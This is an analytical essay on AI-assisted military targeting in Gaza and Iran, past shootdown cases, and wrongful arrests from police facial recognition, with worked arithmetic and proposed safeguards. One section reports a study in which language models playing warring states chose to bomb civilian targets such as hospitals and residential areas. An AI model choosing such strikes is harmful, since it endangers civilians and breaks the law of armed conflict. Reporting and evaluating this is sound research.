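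Israel began its war in Gaza after Hamas and other armed groups attacked it on 7 October 2023. By the army's own figures, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That was more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was about three times as high or more. Gospel, which suggests buildings, and Lavender, which scores people, helped supply these targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that in 2022 Israel's chief of staff said the unit responsible could identify as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year.

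Six intelligence officers anonymously told the journalist Yuval Abraham that in the first weeks Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of its results by hand for about two weeks. When the sample appeared to be 90% accurate, the army reportedly gave officers general approval to adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked people on the list and signalled when they had gone home to their families.

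If 10% of the whole list was wrong, that would be 3,700 people. The reports do not make clear what counted as a correct result. If analysts counted any link to Hamas as correct, the army could lawfully have attacked fewer than 90% of the people on the list.

Two of the officers said the army allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, often with unguided bombs, according to a Guardian report quoted by The Washington Times (2024). +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which draws on interviews with 15 intelligence and security officers, reports that the permitted number could exceed 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

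The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian in 2024 that it directs strikes only at military targets, and it has described its database as "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". In a June 2024 statement, it described Gospel and Lavender as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that human analysts always identify the targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that the tools are only a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". If every target went through that process, the review must have taken longer than 20 seconds.

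Both accounts could be partly true. The 20 seconds was one person's description of their own work, and other units or later stages may have taken longer. A written procedure can also require a careful review that officers skip when they are busy. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that no outsider can fully verify them unless the military opens its systems to inspection. RUSI still thinks the evidence suggests that the army used the tools more for speed than accuracy.

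The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after an Israeli military term for expected civilian casualties. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that intelligence officers and soldiers in the documentary describe civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions. The Jerusalem Post responded in *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* with an interview about how the army uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage.

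### The tool or the limits

If the officers' accounts are accurate, the deaths could have come from trusting a faulty tool, from high casualty limits, or from the number of targets. A hypothetical campaign shows how differently these three factors affect the death toll. In each case a wrongly identified target counts as a civilian, and every strike kills the stated number of bystanders.

| Strikes | Share of targets correctly identified | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilians killed |
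|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 15 | 15,100 |
| 900 (the 100 wrong ones cancelled) | 100% | 15 | 13,500 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5 | 5,100 |
| 100 | 90% | 15 | 1,510 |

A tool that never misidentified a target would reduce civilian deaths by about a tenth, whereas killing five bystanders per strike instead of 15 would reduce them by two-thirds. So when a force accepts many bystander deaths for each low-ranking fighter, misidentification can account for only a small part of the harm. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for Gaza, where many strikes will have killed fewer people than the limit allowed.

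Other reporting supports the view that the limits mattered a great deal. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, while the limit in earlier wars had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said that it had followed the law. Abraham has told GIJN that he concentrates on rules and decisions made at high levels because he considers these the most deadly for Palestinians in Gaza. In *'NAZA'*, their article about the documentary, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional, which would mean that much of it was not a technical mistake.

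Orders also partly explain the alleged failure to check targets. If superiors approve a list and tell officers that they need not examine the evidence, the officers may skip the checks without having any automation bias, and may even distrust the tool. That would fit the experiment Shereshevsky helped to run, in which participants were warier of information from a machine than from human officers. Training officers to be more sceptical would help little if their orders left them no way to act on their doubts.

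Still, the tools matter. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which found that Lavender violates the law of armed conflict. A commander can only use a high casualty limit thousands of times if he has thousands of targets, and a program that finds people at home affects how many of their relatives die with them. Article 57 would require a commander to consider attacking at another time or place if that were feasible.

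### Mass production of lawful targets

Even if every nomination were correct and every strike lawful, the number of strikes could be a problem. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but never requires them. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than they lawfully could, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find any more. Shany and Shereshevsky call this "restraint", and they think tools that produce targets quickly remove much of the practical limit. Where hatred has already weakened the moral limit, the law may be almost the only limit left.

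In one illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. If each of the 100 strikes killed five civilians, the total would be 500. Attacking all 18,250 targets that the AI system found in a year would kill 18,250 civilians, more than 36 times as many, even if each strike killed only one.

The law has no clear way to deal with this total, because it mostly assesses attacks individually. In 2000, judges in another Yugoslav case, Kupreškić, suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might together be unlawful. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing replied that attacks which are each lawful do not become a crime just because there are many of them. Ben Daniel (2026) makes a harsher version of the argument in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He says AI made mass killing in Gaza look like thousands of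 legally defensible decisions, and he calls the result genocide. His charge is about intent as well as technology, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky's argument also applies to an army acting in good faith.

Ben Daniel repeats a published account that raises a difficulty for both versions. Two days into the war, according to this account, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army had no more approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have ordered heavy bombing without any AI. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether armies without these tools would cause much less destruction.

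Shany and Shereshevsky consider several remedies, including a stricter proportionality test for strikes that use decision-support systems. A strike expected to harm more than a fixed number of civilians could be presumed illegal, or armies could use the tools only against high-value targets. Under the presumption, a commander who exceeded the number would have to show why the military advantage justified the harm. By contrast, exceeding the US cut-off value only moves the decision to a more senior officer.

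Shereshevsky admits that it would be hard to agree on what makes a target high-value. The proposal could also encourage a defending force to hide among civilians, since surrounding a headquarters with enough families would make an attack on it presumptively illegal. Article 51(7) already forbids using civilians as shields, but an armed group that ignores that rule could still benefit from the proposed one.

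If the stricter test applied only to strikes that used software, two identical attacks could have different legal status because an analyst found one of the targets by hand. Armies would also have a reason to understate the software's role. And a threshold for each strike does not limit the number of strikes. In the illustration above, one death per strike would be below almost any threshold.

A limit on the total number of civilians endangered would deal with the problem more directly. The New York Times reported that the Israeli military set one on 8 October 2023, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and dropped it two days later. The military described the order as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, told the newspaper that officers might have read it as a quota to fill.

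### Testing whether language models respect targeting law

Lavender and Gospel nominate targets, but armed forces are now also trying out language models that draft whole plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether three general-purpose models would choose unlawful targets in a simulated air war. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

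| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military, so attacking them may be lawful. Civilian targets included hospitals and residential areas. The choice of model made more difference than the region, though the only statistically significant difference in the number of strikes on civilian targets was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

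Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests a short test could miss risks that appear only later in a crisis.

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of its possible actions. That low rate is still serious if one of the targets is a hospital. But half of the listed options were attacks, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall did not compare the models with human players. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards.

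The benchmark measures what a model does when it plays a government at war. It does not show whether a model could alert an officer that the evidence against one man is too weak. To test that, a military could give models and military lawyers the same target files, including some where the law requires the person to be treated as a civilian, and compare how often each would approve the strike. Someone would also have to decide how many wrong approvals were acceptable. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see who sets such limits as central to the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department.

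## Checking machine-generated targets in the time available

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends partly on how many other targets the same people have to check that day, and software can increase that number much faster than an army can train reviewers.

### How many targets a team can check

Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours a day, which gives them 2,400 minutes in total. If software proposes 50 targets a day, they can spend 48 minutes on each. At 500 targets a day they have 4.8 minutes. In general, *n* reviewers who work *h* hours on *T* targets have

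60*nh* / *T*

minutes per target, or half of that if two people must check each one. With invented times, a reviewer might use the 48 minutes like this:

| Check | What the reviewer has to find out | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which recording, image or informant the nomination came from, and whether seemingly separate reports share it | 10 |
| Date | When somebody last confirmed the information, and what has changed since | 8 |
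| Identity | Whether the person or building is what the file says | 15 |
| Civilians nearby | Who lives, works or studies there, and at what hours | 15 |

Reviewers with less than five minutes will probably keep the checks they can do on screen, such as reading the summary and seeing that the coordinates match the building in the picture. They will drop the checks that require looking outside the file, such as searching for public information about the building or asking another agency for its original recording. Those checks are the most likely to show that the whole file is wrong.

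Some checks also involve waiting. A reviewer may need only ten minutes to check a new satellite image, but the image may not arrive until the next morning. A team that must approve targets within the hour can't use it, however many reviewers it has.

Mistakes can therefore grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong, a 48-minute check catches 80% of the errors and a five-minute check catches 20%. Reviewers would miss one wrong target a day if they checked 50 targets for 48 minutes each, and 40 if they checked 500 for five minutes each. These figures assume that reviewers don't tire, and fatigue would make them worse.

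The team could divide its time unevenly. Spending two minutes on each of 500 targets would take 1,000 minutes and leave enough time for 29 full checks. This works if the team can tell from the quick look which 29 need a full check, but an out-of-date file can look ordinary.

### What Maven speeds up

The US military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps officers choose weapons. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a 20-person team from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 war in Iraq. The corps's first test, in 2020, had not gone especially well. By early 2026, every US combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, had licences for the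 system.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in that campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Kahn and colleagues add that Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

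The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 measures staffing but not accuracy, and it doesn't show how many of the 20 were doing any checking. An army could move some of the other 1,980 to verification and examine each target more closely than before, or it could do without them and ask the remaining 20 for more targets.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units that receive targets faster will soon run out of shells unless resupply speeds up too. Target review can become the bottleneck in the same way, but an army can't fix that just by getting files to reviewers faster.

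Armed forces have good reasons to want speed. A mobile launcher can fire and drive away while officers are still discussing it. A faster process can also let them act on newer information. US planners work on a 72-hour cycle for air missions, so their information about a building may be three days old when the aircraft arrives.

Large staffs working slowly have also made terrible mistakes. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases they used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address.

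Human intervention can itself be dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it more safely. But targets vary far more than catapult launches, which are similar enough for engineers to test the computer thoroughly on that task.

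### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first learned of a possible threat.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of too little trust and write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not quite support this account or the opposite view that the crew trusted Aegis too much.

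The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a transponder code that fitted an airliner. Aegis did not label it as an airliner, so the crew had to interpret the data, and military aircraft could send that type of code too. One crew member reported a different code, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought he had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Others reported the plane descending towards the ship, although the recordings show it never stopped climbing.

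The captain acted on his crew's mistaken reports of data that was largely correct. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read its data. The design did not help much. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display. There was no time for a long review, but a second person could have read out the altitude in a few seconds.

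### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its operators a wider picture of the air traffic.

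The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and killed the pilot.

Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that the Patriot crews trusted automated classifications over contradictory human observations. The British inquiry into the Tornado case describes a slightly different problem, in which the Patriot crew had very little other information to check the software against. Telling them to be more sceptical would have given them a reason to hesitate but no way to identify the object. They also risked being hit if they hesitated over a real missile.

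### The school in Minab, 2026

The Minab strike was not decided in minutes. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including more than 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Amnesty's investigation found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary US military inquiry had also found the United States responsible. President Trump had said on 7 March that Iran did it. Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July his administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the inquiry's findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to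 Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

These officials agree that the target information was old. The school had once stood inside the military compound but was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty analysis of satellite images described by Air Force Times. The school later had its own website and social media accounts, and images from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the yard.

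A more serious claim is that commanders knew the information needed checking. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Xinhua report relaying CNN, says two US target databases carried notices requiring staff to update the information before using it, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway for expediency. CNN's sources also said Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts updated the most urgent targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many lower-priority ones with data that was sometimes ten years old. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) cites public reports that one analyst had questioned the assessment of the school as early as 2019. These remain allegations, but they are closely consistent with the capacity problem. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that officials had added hundreds of locations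 to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

There is no public evidence that software chose the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified it as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment on AI because of the inquiry. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

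*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives more detail, mainly from former military officials. They said the compound was probably on a list the US military had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Without a recent image, they would have had little reason to be suspicious.

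Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That is plausible if somebody had set the software to look for schools. Software may also have contributed to the mistake indirectly, though nobody has shown that this happened in Minab. A system that lets an air force strike more targets per day increases the demand for targets, which takes up analysts' time even if the system never processes the school's file.

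The military was also slow to learn from the strike. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that analysts completed two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. An official replied that the separate inquiry had replaced that review. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, although it might have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

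### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for a process in which software selects which options a commander sees. Suppose a program examines 500 buildings and displays only the one it ranks highest. An officer may check that building carefully and never learn that a depot outside the town, with nobody living nearby, would have served the same purpose.

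In a typical case of automation bias, the officer sees both buildings but gives too much weight to the one the program recommends. Training her to be more sceptical might help. In the triage trap she has nothing to compare, so Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

He describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down. The system ranked that camera's feed below others with higher-confidence matches. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could have identified him earlier but had no reason to look at that feed.

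The line between automation bias and the triage trap is less sharp than Talbert suggests. An officer who could open the full list but assumes it contains nothing useful is also showing automation bias. Strictly, she is in the triage trap only if she can't see what the program left out.

Human staff also filter options, because no commander can consider 500 buildings in a morning. But a commander can ask staff officers which options they rejected and why. Software could provide something similar by showing a few rejected options, chosen partly at random, with each recommendation, so that reviewers can check whether the filter is discarding good ones. It should also always list waiting as an option.

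The Minab reviewers may have faced the same difficulty without any AI. If their files listed the building as part of a base and contained only old pictures, they saw nothing to suggest that it might be a school.

### Comparing the remedies

Kahn warns that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough. An armed force can try to make that approval more meaningful in several ways, which would have helped in different cases.

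| Remedy | Vincennes | Tornado | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Minutes at most | A short wait might have saved the plane | Little use without newer information |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | Not relevant | Not relevant | More time for old files |
| Date limit on data | Not relevant | Not relevant | Would have stopped the strike until somebody updated the file |
| Second source | Another person reading the altitude | Another unit's radar picture | A recent image or an internet search |
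| Freedom to slow down | Very little | Very little | Ample, because the building could not move |

A minimum review time also limits output. If every check must take 30 minutes, five reviewers can approve at most 80 targets a day, and a commander who wants 500 needs 32 reviewers. But a reviewer can wait out the 30 minutes without reading anything. Talbert wants the officer who authorises a strike to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. A colleague can check the sentence, though officers in a hurry may start pasting in the same one each time. He also wants software to make questioning a target as easy as approving it, because if a challenge takes five clicks and approval takes one, people will tend to approve.

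A cap of ten targets per reviewer per day would preserve the 48 minutes. It would be easy to audit, but a commander could get around it by calling more people reviewers, and staff may come to treat ten as the number they are expected to reach.

Date limits have to vary with the target. A phone's location may be useless after an hour, whereas a bridge stays where it is, though the people living beside it may change. If the reports about Minab are right, commanders ignored an existing rule on updating the databases. A stricter system would remove an expired target from the list until someone had looked at a recent image. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, so a strict limit would probably block many targets at first.

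If 3,000 files have expired and each takes 15 minutes to update, the work would take 750 hours, or about 19 eight-hour days for the five reviewers. They could easily do this in the years before a war, but not in the final week. Software could help by comparing old and new images and flagging new walls, entrances or playgrounds. A false alarm would only require a second look, but a missed change would be more dangerous if reviewers took the absence of a flag as proof that nothing had changed.

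A rule requiring an independent second source has to specify what happens when none arrives in time. A force planning an attack on a building may be able to wait. A crew that may be under missile attack can't always wait, so the force has to arrange the second source before the crew goes on duty, for example by linking its battery to other radars.

Talbert accepts that safeguards must sometimes be relaxed in missile defence, where a delay of seconds may be fatal. This is reasonable, but the Vincennes and Patriot crews believed they were defending themselves, so the exception would cover the situations in which they killed people by mistake. In those situations, most of the protection has to come from work done beforehand on displays, communications, classification criteria and training with false alarms.

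The freedom to slow down a planned strike is valuable because it gives a commander time for questions that no checklist settles. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or lose the support of a local community. Summers wants allied governments to agree on which judgements humans must continue to make before those governments fully integrate these systems.

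That freedom means little if superiors count strikes and keep asking for more. An air force could strengthen it by letting any officer in the approval process postpone an attack on a fixed building for a day without giving a reason. It could also require a signed explanation from anyone who approves such an attack on expired data.

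## Acting on a computer match in a police investigation

A detective looking for an unknown robber rarely has to decide within minutes, so she can usually check a computer match before acting on it. In an investigative face search, the police compare a picture of someone they can't name with a large collection of photos of named people, often mugshots. Live cameras like those at London Bridge are instead used to find people on a watchlist.

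### From a picture to an arrest

The software scores each photograph by how similar it is to the picture and lists the closest ones. An examiner or detective then picks one candidate or rejects them all. If the police think they have enough evidence against that person, they make an arrest or ask a judge for a warrant.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case in which almost every step went wrong. Two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, and for months the detective, Matthew Shute, couldn't identify them. He then used a facial recognition program to compare a still from a blurry video with a regional collection of more than 250,000 mugshots. The still showed one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The program listed several people as possible matches, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin,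 who had no apparent connection with the crime.

Officers showed the guard photographs of six men. He had a brain injury from the attack and said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture aside and pointed to another man, but an officer kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. In the complaint, police wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified" and did not mention that the case began with a list of lookalikes. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges.

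Police can also misread the similarity score. Robert Dillon is suing police in Florida over his arrest in August 2024 for a crime at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. An officer recorded a "93% match", according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. Dillon rightly objects that the score measures how alike two images are, not how likely he is to be guilty.

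### Database size and thresholds

A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also includes more people who look like him. If the police search *N* photographs, and each photograph of someone other than the offender has a probability *f* of scoring above the threshold, they should expect *Nf* false candidates. The probability of at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The table uses invented error rates and treats each comparison as independent.

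| Photographs searched | Chance that a wrong photograph passes the threshold | False candidates expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 250,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2,500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 92% |

A stricter threshold offsets the extra false matches that a larger database produces, but it also misses more offenders, especially if the picture is poor. Some police searches have no real threshold and list the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. If the offender is not in the database, everyone on that list is innocent of the crime.

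The value of *f* also varies between groups of people. US government tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people whom The Washington Post identified were Black. Software has improved since 2019, and the best programs are almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the newspaper that nobody had independently tested how accurate the technology is as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

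### Why a witness adds so little

The software's top candidate is the person who looks most like the offender out of perhaps hundreds of thousands. Even if he is innocent, he will tend to look more like the offender than the other men in a photo lineup, whom the police chose from a much smaller group. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, said of witnesses shown such a lineup, "Of course they're going to pick him." The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented one of the people wrongly arrested, calls such a lineup rigged in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

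Suppose the offender is in the database in 40% of cases, and the search ranks him first in 80% of those. The top candidate is then the offender in 32% of cases. Suppose also a witness picks the offender from a lineup 60% of the time when he is in it. The value of the witness's choice depends on how often she would pick an innocent suspect.

| New evidence against the top candidate | Chance of this evidence if he is innocent | Chance that he is the offender |
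|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| The witness picks him, and he is a close lookalike | 40% | 41% |
| The witness picks him, and he looks no more like the offender than the others do | 10% | 74% |
| His phone was at the scene | 2% | 95% |

The last row uses an assumed 90% chance that phone records would place the real offender at the scene. Phone records are much stronger corroboration because an innocent man's looks do not affect where his phone was.

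An officer who compares the two photographs herself has the same problem as the witness, and she also knows that the computer chose the man. The order of the computer's list can influence experts too. In a 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print when the computer had put it near the top.

### Robert Williams and Detroit's rules

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, looked through hundreds of possible matches to a still from the security video and picked Robert Williams. She later told lawyers that she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern". Police then showed a shop employee a lineup of six photographs, including one of Williams. According to BridgeDetroit, the employee had not been there during the theft and had only seen the video, so he was also just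 comparing pictures.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours. The city had no policy on facial recognition when it ran the search, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In June 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The settlement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, includes these requirements:

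- Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and home invasions, and only with still images.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a candidate before a detective receives the name.
- Police need independent, reliable evidence against the candidate before they put him in a lineup, and the witness must have seen the offender in person.
- The lineup may not contain the photograph that the search found. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the pictures one at a time.
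- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. The detective needs further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders.
- Police must attach the report on the search to any request for a warrant.

That report must record how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If the database holds ten pictures of a man and the software matched only one, the match may be a coincidence of lighting or angle. The report must also record any changes examiners made to the original image.

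The new rules seem to have greatly reduced use of the software. Detroit police ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, a fall the department attributes to the stricter policy. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how many searches had led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can say how many crimes went unsolved because police ran fewer searches. The police also said they had completed an audit of past arrests required by the settlement, but could not immediately provide the findings.

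### How often police arrest on a match alone

The Washington Post identified 75 US police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people after a software match, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

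The investigation found that 15 of 23 departments (65%) had done this, which establishes that the practice was widespread. The share of arrests made this way remains unknown, because a department that did it once counts the same as one that always does it. The departments were also not a random sample, and those with the worst habits may have kept the worst records.

Later reports suggest that the problem continues. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and the ACLU of Florida put the number at 15 when Dillon sued in June 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports further wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition and poor investigation, including one by the sheriff's office in Jacksonville. These are only the cases that became public, and a defendant may never learn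 that the software was used, because in most US states no law expressly requires police or prosecutors to disclose it.

In several of the later cases, evidence passed between many people. Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank told one county's police that facial recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams and that the first county was investigating her. All three police forces then treated her as a suspect because of one search by an unnamed person.

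Angela Lipps of Tennessee was in custody for about six months over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Part of her detention was due to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, an investigator in West Fargo ran a facial recognition search on a photograph from a fake identity card that the thief had used. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it, so even a correct match might not have been evidence against her. A detective in neighbouring Fargo then requested the warrant. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that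 Fargo had asked a judge to dismiss her lawsuit.

### Broken rules and weak rules

Some of these arrests broke a clear rule, but others complied with a rule that was too weak.

| Person arrested | Rule at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | None on facial recognition when police ran the search | The only witness had not seen the theft |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis | A match should not be the sole basis for any decision | An officer steered the witness |
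| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | A match may not be the sole basis for an arrest | The victim picked her from a lineup |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | Matches are only leads | Officers allegedly had no clear instructions for checking them |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | Matches are only leads | The detective allegedly relied on the match alone |

Police can obey a ban on arresting people on a match "alone" and still have almost no independent evidence, as Woodruff's case shows. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The match was not their sole basis, because the victim had also picked her out of a lineup. The 2024 settlement closes this gap by stating that adding a lineup identification to a match is not enough for an arrest.

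Better judgement could also have prevented the arrest. Detroit's police chief, James White, said the software had done what it was designed to do and blamed the handling of the lineup. According to Biometric Update, he said the lead detective knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant, but did not go back and ask them about it. A written policy is unlikely to mention pregnancy, but a detective checking whether she had the wrong woman would have noticed the pregnancy.

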